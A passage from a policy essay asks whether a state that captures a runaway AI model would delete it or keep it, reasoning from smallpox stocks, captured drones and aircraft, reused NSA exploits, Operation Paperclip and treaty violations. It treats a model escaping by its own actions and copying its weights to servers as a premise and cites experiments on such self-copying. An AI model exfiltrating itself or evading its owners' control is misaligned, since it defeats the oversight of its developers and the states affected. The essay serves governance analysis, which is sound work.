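The scientists who wanted to keep the virus had good reasons. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argued that variola alters the human immune response in ways researchers were only beginning to understand, and that further study might need the intact virus. The research has also led to tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, which US regulators approved in 2018. Member states have since credited the research programme with helping against mpox, a related disease that is still spreading.

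The need for live smallpox virus has varied by purpose. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that no new vaccine work required it. They were divided about diagnostic tests, and most thought that drug development still needed it. Tecovirimat had already been developed, but they wanted a second drug that worked differently. WHO later reported early signs of resistance to tecovirimat in rare patients who needed long treatment.

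Critics saw this as a way to avoid ever finishing. People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* complained to WHO that a 2011 review had found the research nearly complete, yet the number of approved projects was not falling. WHO reported that every live-virus proposal approved for 2013–2014 requested an extension. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* went further, accusing the United States of convening an expert committee to supply a scientific rationale for a policy it had already chosen. This accusation comes from campaigners, and the drugs show that the science was not merely a pretext. Still, a government with a sound scientific reason for keeping something may also want it for other reasons.

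Advances in genetics then gave both sides a new argument. In 2016 Canadian researchers made live horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Two years earlier, The Scientist reported that Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two colleagues had argued that the ability to recreate variola made more vaccine research necessary and put the virus's final destruction in doubt. Damon is an expert, but her employer holds the Atlanta stock and so has an interest in the question. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* starts from the same fact but recommends destruction, because the stocks are less necessary if scientists can recreate the virus, and once the stocks are gone, the world will know that any new case is deliberate.

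### The Soviet smallpox weapon

One of the two authorised holders, the Soviet Union, was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme. In 1971, before eradication, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet city on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, published the secret official report on the outbreak, which Soviet authorities had withheld from WHO even though they were obliged to report the outbreak. They concluded that it could have begun with a field test of weaponised virus on an island in the Aral Sea. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quoted Burgasov, a former Soviet official, who said that airborne smallpox from the island had infected a technician on a passing ship, and that he himself had told the head of the KGB about it.

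The weapons work continued after eradication. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, said after defecting that the work expanded in the 1980s and produced tons of weaponised virus. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* cautions that very little information is available about the extent of this work, so the quantity rests mainly on his word. The wider programme is much better established. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty banning biological weapons. Russian officials later denied it again, and the Soviet documents remain classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from defectors and former employees.

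B's case depends little on whether the weapon came from the authorised stock in Moscow. WHO had reduced the number of official holders from 75 laboratories to two, but one of the two governments had a weapons programme at other sites, which an inspection of the official freezer would not have revealed.

### What carries over to AI

B would likely postpone deleting the weights, just as destruction of the smallpox stocks was postponed. It could promise in good faith to keep them for only six months and then find, as the smallpox researchers did, that the first results raised new questions. The scientists doing the work would also be the best qualified to judge whether it was finished.

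States can also lose track of what they hold. In 2014 workers at a US facility found 16 decades-old vials labelled as smallpox virus or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, including a previously unrecorded strain. A misplaced file containing an AI system would be easier to overlook than a box of vials, and anyone who found it could copy it.

Other parts of the smallpox precedent don't apply to AI models. A virus in a freezer gets out only if someone is careless or malicious, but a model may escape through its own actions once researchers run it. Making a smallpox weapon also requires production plants and usually field tests, which leave traces, possibly including the Aralsk outbreak. A government can use a research model for attacks without building anything new. Smallpox also spreads across borders and is hard to use safely against an enemy, while a model can do ordinary, profitable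 work every day, so more parts of B's government would want to keep it.

Two differences from the smallpox case favour short-term study. Smallpox had stopped spreading by the time governments argued about the stocks, but other instances of B's system may still be running, so research could prevent immediate harm. Defences against smallpox are as relevant now as they were in 1980, whereas a captured model soon falls behind newer ones, so an honest investigator would have less reason than a virologist to ask for decades of study.

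### Telling honest study from disguised acquisition

A state that keeps a copy as a weapon will give the same explanation as one that keeps it for research. Outsiders can better judge the state's purpose by asking who holds the copy, who may observe the work, what experiments researchers run, and when they will delete the copy.

The copy should be held by an agency that gains from understanding the system and has no use for its skills, such as a body that investigates accidents. If B's cyber command holds it, B's stated purpose of studying the system is hard to believe. B could also hold the copy jointly with A. WHO's rules for smallpox allow only two named laboratories to keep the virus, and no other laboratory may have more than 20% of its genetic material.

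If B keeps a copy secretly, no outsider can monitor it, whatever B intends. WHO teams visit both smallpox repositories every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to VECTOR in November 2025 and one to Atlanta in spring 2026, where WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction. The Atlanta visit went ahead after the US left WHO (Health Policy Watch), so a state may accept inspectors even when its relations with their organisation are poor. But the Soviet programme shows that visits to a declared site are not enough. Inspectors of an AI laboratory would also need records of what its chips had run and some way to look for copies elsewhere.

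WHO must approve any research with live smallpox virus in advance, and it forbids genetic engineering of the virus. B could likewise publish a list of experiments and let outsiders object. A forensic purpose would cover tests of how the model hides or how well a filter detects it, but not attacks on copies of A's military networks. Other work, such as retraining the model to obey its captors, would be harder to classify, because it could be safety research but would also be the first step towards using the model.

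B should set a deletion date before the research starts and delete the copy on that date unless people outside the laboratory agree to an extension. The smallpox deadlines had little effect because the Assembly kept postponing them and the two holders did not act without it. The vials that turned up in 2014 are a better model. Scientists moved them to the authorised laboratory, sequenced the virus, then destroyed every specimen in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. B could similarly invite A to watch it wipe a disk, although A would still have to worry about hidden copies.

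## How much a captured system would be worth

The officials in B who want to keep the runaway model, whether to use or study it, assume that it is worth having. States have captured one another's aircraft and hacking tools before, and some gained far more than others. How much they gained depended mostly on whether they had the skills and factories to exploit what they captured, and on how long it stayed useful.

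### The American drone that Iran kept

In early December 2011 the United States lost a stealth reconnaissance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, over Iran. The CIA was flying it, probably to watch Iran's nuclear sites. It came down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside the country. Iranian state television soon showed it almost intact, with a dent in the left wing and anti-American banners covering the underside.

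The two governments have never agreed on how it got there. Iran first said its forces had shot the drone down, then that a cyberwarfare unit had taken control of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave the most detailed version, from an unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists jammed the link to the drone's pilots, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The two sites differ in altitude by a few metres, and the engineer said this error had damaged the underside, which was the reason for the banners.

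US officials blamed a malfunction. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the Monitor that the Iranian method was possible but not easy, and The Washington Times (2011) argued that such a fragile aircraft would not have survived an uncontrolled crash. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted Iran's account. Some American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which need no GPS signal. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, still describes the circumstances as not fully explained. Iran gained more if it hijacked the drone than if the drone malfunctioned, because it might then be able to hijack others.

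American officials knew at once that the drone was down in eastern Iran, and at first thought that Iran had not noticed. According to Fox News' *U.S. Considered Sending Commandos to Get Drone Downed in Iran*, they considered three plans. They could send a team to recover the wreck, using either American commandos based in Afghanistan or allied agents already inside Iran; send a team in secretly to blow it up; or bomb it from the air. They rejected all three because Iran might discover the operation, and an official said that sending an assault team could have led Iran to accuse the United States of an act of war. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Won't Recover Drone in Iran* (2011) adds that they hoped Iran would overlook the crash, until Iranian media announced it. Dick Cheney, the former vice-president, later said that President Obama should have ordered an airstrike immediately. A bomb could have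 destroyed the one aircraft, but it might not eliminate a file, because B may have copied it.

Obama instead asked for the drone back. General Hossein Salami, deputy head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, answered that "no one returns the symbol of aggression" to the party that sent it. The National Interest reported in *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?* that in 2014 another Guards commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, called the drone a war trophy and suggested that the Americans might get an Iranian model of it if they lifted sanctions.

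### What Iran got out of it

According to Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, Hajizadeh claimed in April 2012 that Iranian experts had already mastered the aircraft and read its data, which supposedly showed that it had helped watch Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. In 2013 Iran released film from the drone's camera, and in May 2014 it displayed a copy of the drone next to the original.

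Outsiders at first doubted Iran's copy of the RQ-170. In November 2014 Iran broadcast a video of a copy in flight, with a civilian helicopter keeping up with it. An aerospace engineer familiar with the RQ-170 told The National Interest that the copy looked like a radio-controlled model about a fifth of the original's size. Two years later the Guards unveiled the Saeqeh, a version with four guided bombs underneath. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*, carrying bombs outside the body would ruin its stealth, and Iran might still be years from reproducing the original's electronics.

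On 10 February 2018 one of the Iranian copies took off near Palmyra in Syria, crossed northern Jordan and entered Israeli airspace, where an Apache helicopter shot it down. Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force told reporters that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the American aircraft (Defense News, 2018). Bar identified the drone as a Shahed 171, the jet-powered copy, but the Israeli analyst Tal Inbar saw no trail of hot air from a jet engine in the video. *The Drone Shot Down by Israel Was an Iranian Copy* (Morris and Eglash, 2018) quotes another military spokesman, who could not confirm that it was a Saeqeh either. Whichever model it was, Israel had tracked it from takeoff, so its stealth was not good enough to get past a modern air defence.

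Iran has kept building copies of the RQ-170. The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes* (2026) describes a 2023 video in which workers lift drone bodies out of moulds and line them up for assembly. It also cites an Iranian analyst who lists copies at 40%, 60% and 100% of the original's size. In April 2026 an American strike destroyed one on the ground, although it may have been a decoy.

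Analysts still disagree about how much Iran has gained from the RQ-170. Ynetnews' *Iran's 'mini B-2'* counts Iran as one of only two Middle Eastern countries with stealth aircraft that have seen combat. The IISS credits Iran with several smaller designs inspired by the RQ-170, but says its drone industry still smuggles in Austrian engines for its larger models and struggles to get good sensors.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a copy. The drone's shape was the easy part to reproduce. *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?*, a Brookings commentary from the week of the capture, noted that the basic design of a stealth aircraft was already common knowledge. Iran could learn things unavailable elsewhere from the coatings, the electronics and above all the sensors, which may have included a radar that can scan without giving the aircraft away. According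 to the commentary, Iran probably lacked the skills or factories to reproduce these in a major way, and would profit more from propaganda and from trading access to the wreck with countries such as China and Russia. Apart from Iran's own claims, there is little public evidence that it ever reproduced the sensors.

The Iranian drone that has mattered most in war, the cheap Shahed 136 that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, is not a copy of the RQ-170. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Who Copied Who?* calls it an original Iranian design, separates its family from the RQ-170's, and treats any technical benefit to the wider fleet as an inference. IISS traces the Shahed 136 to Israel's Harpy, which Iranian engineers copied in the mid-2010s and then enlarged. The company behind that copy had earlier copied an Israeli Hermes 200 that crash-landed in Iran, and enlarged it into the Shahed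 129, one of the country's most widely used large drones. If IISS is right, Iran gained more from simple aircraft that its factories could build than from the RQ-170, the most advanced aircraft it ever captured.

None of this has deterred Iran. The Monitor's engineer said the Guards knew the RQ-170 might be rigged to destroy itself but "were so excited they could not stay away". In November 2026 an adviser to the Guards said that Iranian experts were reverse-engineering equipment captured in that year's war with the United States, according to *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

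### A bomber worth copying and a fighter worth inspecting

The Soviet Union did much better with an American bomber. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the aircraft, and Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Engineers took one bomber apart and measured every piece, and Soviet factories had to learn to make materials and instruments they had never made. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947 and gave the Soviet Union a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb. Soviet industry was already fairly close to being able to build such an aircraft, and Stalin was willing to reorganise much of it to close the gap, two advantages that Iran lacked with the RQ-170.

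The MiG-25 gave the West a more accurate and less alarming estimate of a rival's best interceptor. Western air forces had feared that it was both very fast and very agile. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying one to Hakodate in Japan. The American and Japanese specialists who dismantled it found a heavy aircraft, made largely of steel and with vacuum tubes in its electronics, that performed superbly in a straight line but poorly in a dogfight. Nobody in the West wanted to copy it, and Japan returned it in crates before the end of the year, after the specialists had learned what they wanted to know.

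B might learn something similar from the runaway model. A few weeks of tests could show that A's technology is weaker than B's generals had feared, and B could benefit from knowing that without keeping the model. The Tu-4 is the better comparison for officials who want to use the model for years.

### Hacking tools that changed hands

The nearest precedent for software changing hands is the reuse of hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is a better guide to how easily this can happen than an aircraft is. These tools usually contain an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in other software to get into a computer or gain control of it.

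An attacker has to send an exploit to the victim's computer, so the victim, or anyone else watching the network, can get a copy by recording the traffic. Their engineers can replay it on a test machine, work out which flaw it uses and write their own version. They can then use it against any computer that still has the flaw, including computers in the country that built the original.

This may have happened in 2016. *Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group of that name that used a version of an NSA tool for opening a hidden way into a computer. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong that March and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. A mysterious group called the Shadow Brokers did not publish that tool until more than a year later. Symantec avoids naming countries, but CBS News reported that Buckeye is linked to China.

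Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tool, but given the timing and the code's structure, it thinks the group may have reconstructed it from captured network traffic, perhaps after observing an NSA attack. It finds less support for theft from a badly secured server or an insider leak. Buckeye also improved on what it had. Its delivery method used two Windows flaws, one of which the NSA's leaked tools did not use, and within six months the group had a version that worked on more types of computer. A Symantec director told CBS News that the group had used the tools undetected for two years.

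The second case involves a more complete theft. Microsoft had attributed an exploit, later nicknamed Jian, to another Chinese group, APT31. It let an intruder already inside a Windows computer take full control of it. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021), of the security firm Check Point, found that it was a replica of an NSA exploit from at least 2013. One clue was that Jian collected a long description of the victim's operating system but used only three items from it. The rest made sense only as a leftover from the larger NSA toolkit. The researchers have strong evidence that APT31 had the original files and not just a recording of an attack.

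APT31 made its replica in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw. A team at Lockheed Martin, which makes the RQ-170, caught the tool, so APT31 may have used it against an American target.

These copies took far less time to make than Iran's drones. The NSA kept its own versions throughout and probably did not know that anyone else had them. But an exploit is worth much less once the software's maker fixes the flaw, because it then works only on computers without the update.

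B would get a more complete copy of a rogue AI system than Buckeye got of its tool. Buckeye probably had to rebuild the tool from fragments, whereas a model that copies itself to a server, as models did in the experiments by Air and colleagues, brings all of its weights. And if the model can find new flaws, it keeps much of its value after someone fixes the ones it has already found.

### What B could use immediately, and what it would lack

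B's technicians could load the weights onto suitable chips and have a working model within days, perhaps hours, without reverse-engineering them. Iran had to reverse-engineer the RQ-170 drone it captured, and after fifteen years it still has no confirmed equal of the original.

The number of chips would limit how much work the model could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one instance needs eight chips. A ministry with 800 chips could then run a hundred instances, while a company in A with 80,000 could run ten thousand. A hundred instances that could program well around the clock would be very useful to the ministry, but they would not make B equal to A. B would also need engineers who can keep the chips running, connect the model to useful tools and check what it produces. Few people have these skills, and in a small country most of them may already work for somebody else.

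B would also lack the means to make the next model. The weights don't contain the training data or reveal the developer's methods. Soviet factories learned a good deal about building bombers by making the Tu-4, but B's engineers would learn much less about building AI by running the captured model. The United States gained that kind of expertise after the Second World War by recruiting German scientists and engineers in Operation Paperclip. B might recover some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own models on the captured model's answers. That takes more chips and skill, and the result usually falls short of the original on the hardest tasks.

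Iran gained from showing the RQ-170 drone on television, but B couldn't boast about its copy of the model while hiding it from A. B could still trade copies for things other governments have, but each trade would make the model less exclusive and raise the chance that A finds out.

### How fast a captured model falls behind

The RQ-170 entered service in 2007, and the United States still flies it. AI models become outdated much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models had reached up to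 27 hours.

If that pace continues and B's copy stays as it is, the best models' time horizon after *t* months will be 2^(*t*/3.6) times the copy's. That is about three and a third doublings a year, or a factor of ten. In the table, B captures a model with a time horizon of 27 hours on a day when no better model exists.

| Time since capture | Best models' lead over B's copy | Best models' time horizon |
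|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 54 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

After a year, the best models could do half of the tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks, while B's copy could still do only half of those that take 27 hours. Soviet engineers needed about three years to get from the first interned B-29 to a flying copy. At METR's pace, the length of tasks the best models can do would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. B can start using the model at once, and needs to if the model is to be worth much against A.

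The table probably makes B look better off than it is, since the company in A may already have had something better in its laboratory when the model escaped. But METR's trend covers mostly software, and nobody knows whether it will last another year.

A captured model can still do everything it could do on the day of its capture, so falling to a tenth of the best time horizon doesn't make it a tenth as useful. If B wants it to translate intercepted messages or maintain government software, it will be about as good at that in two years as it is now. It loses value fastest in direct competition with A, because A's newer models could find and fix flaws in A's networks before B's copy finds them.

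### Could the captured model improve itself?

B's officials can answer this arithmetic by arguing that a model that is good at AI research, unlike an aircraft, could help design a better model. B could have the copy make its own code run faster on scarce chips, retrain it on new data, or set it to work on a successor.

This could make capture much more valuable, particularly for a state that has chips but few AI researchers. To keep up with A, though, B would have to improve its models as fast as the leading companies do. Suppose the captured model helps B double its best model's time horizon every 7.2 months, half as fast as the best models elsewhere. After a year, that time horizon would be 3.2 times as long as it was at capture, but the best models' would be ten times as long, so B would have fallen behind by a factor of 3.2. After two years, the factor would be ten.

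That will be difficult because the company in A has the same model, the people who made it, and probably far more chips for experiments. A can get the same research help from the model on a larger scale. B would do better against a third state that has no comparable model. B would also have to let a system that has already escaped from one owner write the code for its successor, which is among the riskiest ways to use it.

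### When the prize is large, and when it is small

The value of a captured model to B depends on how much better it is than the best model B could build itself or download as an openly published (open-weight) model. By that measure, even a country with no AI industry may gain little from capture, because as of December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

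If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, and open-weight models stay *g* months behind the frontier, a captured frontier model would start with a time horizon roughly 2^(*g*/3.6) times that of the best open-weight model. Open-weight models would match it after *g* months.

| How far open-weight models trail | Captured model's lead on the first day | Its lead three months later |
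|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | None |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.7 times |

With a three-month gap, B would risk a confrontation with A and a containment failure at home for an advantage that would last only three months. B would spend much of that time setting up the machines and deciding who may use them. With a twelve-month gap, B would have a system it could not get legally for a year, and could do a lot with it in the first few months.

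An open-weight model is sometimes a poor substitute even when the gap is short. Its developer may have removed dangerous skills before publishing it, so a military or intelligence agency might still prefer the runaway model, which has shown that it can break into computers. The captured model may also be the one that A's ministries and companies use every day. B could then study it for weaknesses, much as Brookings expected Iran to learn how to defend against the RQ-170. This would be useful for as long as A kept using the model, however good open-weight models became.

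A captured system is therefore worth most to a state that is far behind in AI but has plenty of chips and good engineers, at a time when open-weight models are also far behind. A state with its own leading AI company would gain less capability and mostly learn about A. A state without chips could do little with the file except sell it, and buyers would pay less for it every month.

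## Whether states give up dangerous capabilities

A government that wants a captured model may still delete it because its officials think keeping it would be wrong, they have made a promise, or a treaty forbids keeping it. State A is relying on such a reason when it asks state B to delete everything. No state is known to have faced such a request about an AI system. But many have had to choose between obeying a rule and having something dangerous that they wanted, such as weapons scientists, germs, nerve gas or nuclear bombs, and while some broke the rule, others destroyed what they had.

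### Operation Paperclip

By the summer of 1945 the US Army was holding hundreds of the engineers who had built the V-2, Germany's long-range ballistic missile. On 20 July the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, started a secret programme, soon known as Operation Paperclip, to bring selected German specialists to America. They justified it at first as a way to shorten the war against Japan, but the programme kept growing after that war ended a few weeks later.

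Some Americans had already warned against hiring the rocket team. In Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, the historian Brian Crim describes a report by Walter Jessel, a German-Jewish refugee and US intelligence officer. In June 1945 Jessel had orders to separate the team's technicians from its Nazi enforcers. In his diary he called the whole team "unrepentant Nazis" who knew their bargaining power. Almost all of them told him that war between America and Russia was near, and some were toying with the idea of selling their services to the Russians. Jessel's superiors read his report and hired the team. Crim also quotes Major General Hugh Knerr, who had argued a week earlier that the United States was alarmingly backward in many fields and would stay years behind unless it took both the German equipment and the people who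 had developed it.

Counts of the recruits vary with the years and people included. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) counts 642 specialists who entered the United States between May 1945 and December 1952. Crim puts the total by 1962 at about 1,500, nine in ten of whom stayed for good. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' staff memorandum *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995) counts at least 1,600 people up to the early 1970s, including the scientists' dependents.

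President Truman approved an expanded programme on 3 September 1946, on the condition that recruiters not take anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi Party or had actively supported Nazi militarism. According to Nuremberg.media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021), this formally excluded most of the scientists, including the rocket designers Wernher von Braun and Arthur Rudolph and the physician Hubertus Strughold, all of whom the Allies had previously classed as security threats. But "nominal" was open to interpretation. Party membership alone did not disqualify a candidate, as Hagmann notes, and many recruits said they had joined only as a formality.

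The agency in charge, the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), had little patience with the condition. Its director, navy captain Bosquet Wev, complained to the State Department in March 1948 that officials who still worried about Nazi ties were "beating a dead Nazi horse" when Communism was the far greater threat. A month later he told his superiors that nearly all the party members among the scientists had joined because of pressures every German faced. He warned that the Russians might get the scientists if immigration officials kept delaying.

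Wev's agency also controlled the files. In a 1991 book reproduced in Exploring Real History's *Secret Agenda* (2017), the journalist Linda Hunt writes that in 1948 JIOA officers changed the records of scientists they wanted, removing evidence of war crimes and ardent Nazism. An author interviewed by Michigan Public (2014) similarly describes superiors asking Army intelligence staff to rewrite dossiers. Crim told DJangi (2025), in *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S.*, that the paperclip on a dossier signalled that investigators should give it only a cursory look. The Advisory Committee's staff were more careful, reporting the charge that recruits had entered in breach of policy as an allegation and asking for more research.

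Two of the files show how the condition worked in practice. According to an intelligence report of April 1947, Strughold's successful career under Hitler meant that he must have agreed with Nazism, though his colleagues called him indifferent or opposed to it. Wev granted him a security certificate in September 1948. Asked on a 1952 form whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organisation, Strughold answered, "Not in my opinion." Rudolph had been operations director at a factory where slave labourers built V-2s. J. Weekly reports, from a Justice Department history of its Nazi-hunting unit, that Rudolph told American investigators in 1947 he had attended a hanging of inmates accused of sabotage, and that immigration officials admitted him anyway. Rudolph later helped develop the Saturn V moon rocket, then gave up his citizenship and left the country in 1984, while the department was investigating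 him.

The public knew about the programme almost from the start, since the New York Times reported the specialists' arrival in November 1945, but officials hid who the specialists were. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, a newspaper column about medical experiments on concentration camp inmates drove one recruit, Walter Schreiber, to Argentina in 1952. Journalists and lawyers didn't uncover most of the story until the 1970s and 1980s. The Justice Department completed its history in 2006 but withheld parts of it from the public. The National Security Archive (2010), a private group, had to sue for it, and former officials eventually leaked the full text. The department replied that the history was an unfinished draft with many errors.

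Truman's condition was weak because JIOA, the agency that applied it, wanted the scientists. JIOA recruited them and also compiled the dossiers on them. A prime minister's order in B to delete the model unless B can hold it safely may likewise accomplish very little if the laboratory that wants the model writes the safety assessment. Still, Wev's complaints about delay show that scruples in the State and Justice Departments slowed the programme, though they did not stop it.

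General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, did turn the Germans away. In November 1946 he wrote that he did not want foreign scientists to have any contact with atomic work, because he thought the security of American information would get out of control if they saw it. He did not object to carefully screened physicists settling in the country and working on other things. Groves's project already led the world in its field and had secrets to lose, whereas the rocket officers thought they were behind.

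### Keeping the scientists from Moscow

American officials wanted both "exploitation" of the Germans, which meant using their knowledge, and "denial", which meant keeping it from the Soviet Union. Denial became more important than exploitation as relations with Moscow worsened. In the summer of 1946, a telegram in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File* told the American commander in Europe that Washington was considering adding denial to Paperclip's aims, admitting up to 1,000 specialists at a time and letting their families come. A British government paper in the History Commons archive warned that Soviet war potential would increase significantly if German experts moved to Russia, and noted that the Americans were about to remove 1,000 of them for this reason. By 1949, Hagmann found, American officials had a list of Austrians whose return to Austria they wanted to prevent "at all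 costs", including the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli.

The fear was justified. In the early hours of 22 October 1946, seven weeks after Truman's approval, Soviet troops and security police went to the homes of more than 2,000 German specialists in the Soviet zone and put them and their families, over 6,000 people in all, on trains to the Soviet Union. The Soviets called this Operation Osoaviakhim. Both powers took scientists from the country they had just defeated, and each could cite the other's actions to justify its own.

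The American effort to deny German scientists to the Soviet Union did not work very well. In CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an official called it "almost a complete failure". The Soviet Union had taken a number of outstanding atomic specialists before the Americans organised themselves, and American offers of jobs, reopened laboratories and extra rations were too vague to hold many of the others. One physicist, Josef Schintlmeister, came back to the American zone to recruit colleagues for the Soviet programme. American officials had no firm job to offer him and considered kidnapping him or making the Soviets distrust him, but he returned to Russia. Hagmann adds that in 1967 an American court sent William Whalen, a former director of JIOA, to prison for passing military secrets to the Soviet Union.

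Exploitation was more successful, though perhaps less so than one might expect from the moon landing. Crim told DJangi that von Braun saved the United States a few years of missile development, but that the lasting effect on American science was smaller than people imagine. Hagmann rates the contribution more highly and looks beyond rockets. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist who came to the United States under Paperclip, patented a way to electrically separate the parts of a single chip, a method that became important to the integrated circuit.

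B's officials may well repeat the American argument that a rival will get the model if they don't keep it. That argument makes much less sense for a model than for a scientist, whom a state can keep from everyone else by hiring him. If B holds the only copy within a rival's reach, deleting that copy keeps the model from the rival more reliably than guarding it would. If the rival already has a copy, B can no longer keep the model from it. Either way, B's remaining reason to keep the model is to use it.

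### Immunity for the scientists of Unit 731

In Japan, the United States wanted data more than it wanted people. Unit 731 was the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in occupied China. Its complex near Harbin grew to about 3,000 staff, many of them from Japan's best universities, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. They infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases to study the effects, and killed thousands of people.

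American investigators offered the unit's scientists immunity from prosecution in return for their results. BioEdge recounts that an Army task force decided the data were worth more to the United States than a trial. Officials also wanted to keep the information from the Soviets. American scientists opposed the prosecutions and won over the Army's lawyers. Writers quoted by BioEdge suspect, though they call it conjecture, that the Americans compared their own slow progress with Japan's and appreciated what the Japanese had achieved by working without scruples.

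The United States also gave members of Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit, cash and other rewards on top of immunity. Reed (2023) describes the evidence, two memoranda written in July 1947 by Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, head of intelligence for the American occupation. Tsuneishi, who found them in the US National Archives in 2005, explains their significance in *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*. When the Soviet Union tried twelve members of the Japanese programme at Khabarovsk in 1949, American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. American journalists documented the immunity deal in the early 1980s, more than thirty years after it was made.

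People still disagree about what the United States gained from the bargain. Johnson (2021) argues from testimony at Khabarovsk that the experiments were scientifically rigorous and that the data met American researchers' expectations. Other writers have thought that the experiments added little to what American laboratories already knew. Even rigorous experiments could have only confirmed what others had found by other means. The Americans also had to agree to the bargain before they could read everything they would receive. B would be in a similar position, knowing that the model can escape but not what else it can do.

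### Weapons that states kept after signing treaties

Unlike Paperclip and the Unit 731 deal, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme broke a disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons, on 10 April 1972, the day it opened for signature. Within about two years its leaders had created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and used it to expand the weapons programme. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

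The Soviet motives were partly rivalry and partly technical ambition. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe him. Leading biologists had also told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon and that the country was falling behind in the science. If the Americans really had disarmed, a secret Soviet programme would be worth even more. Under the simple formula for relative gains, a side scores highest when it secretly keeps a capability that the other side deletes.

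Concealment was easy because the same fermenters can grow vaccine strains or anthrax, and the treaty provided no inspectors. A leak of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but firm evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. That was 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, and Yeltsin did not admit to the programme until three years later.

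Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal in under a year, during a civil war. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with inspectors, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of these left the country by June 2014, and foreign facilities and a specially equipped American ship destroyed almost all of them.

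Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, began finding gaps in the declaration in 2014, and Syrian officials repeatedly amended it. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched the method used to make Syria's declared stock. President Assad was still fighting for survival and could use chemical weapons to frighten people out of rebel towns. After his government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than he had declared.

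Assad gave up only some of Syria's chemical weapons, but this still did some good because the destroyed chemicals could no longer be used to kill people. A state can't partly give up an AI model in this way, because if it deletes 999 copies and hides one, it can make the other 999 again in an afternoon.

### A wanted man whom Russia left alone

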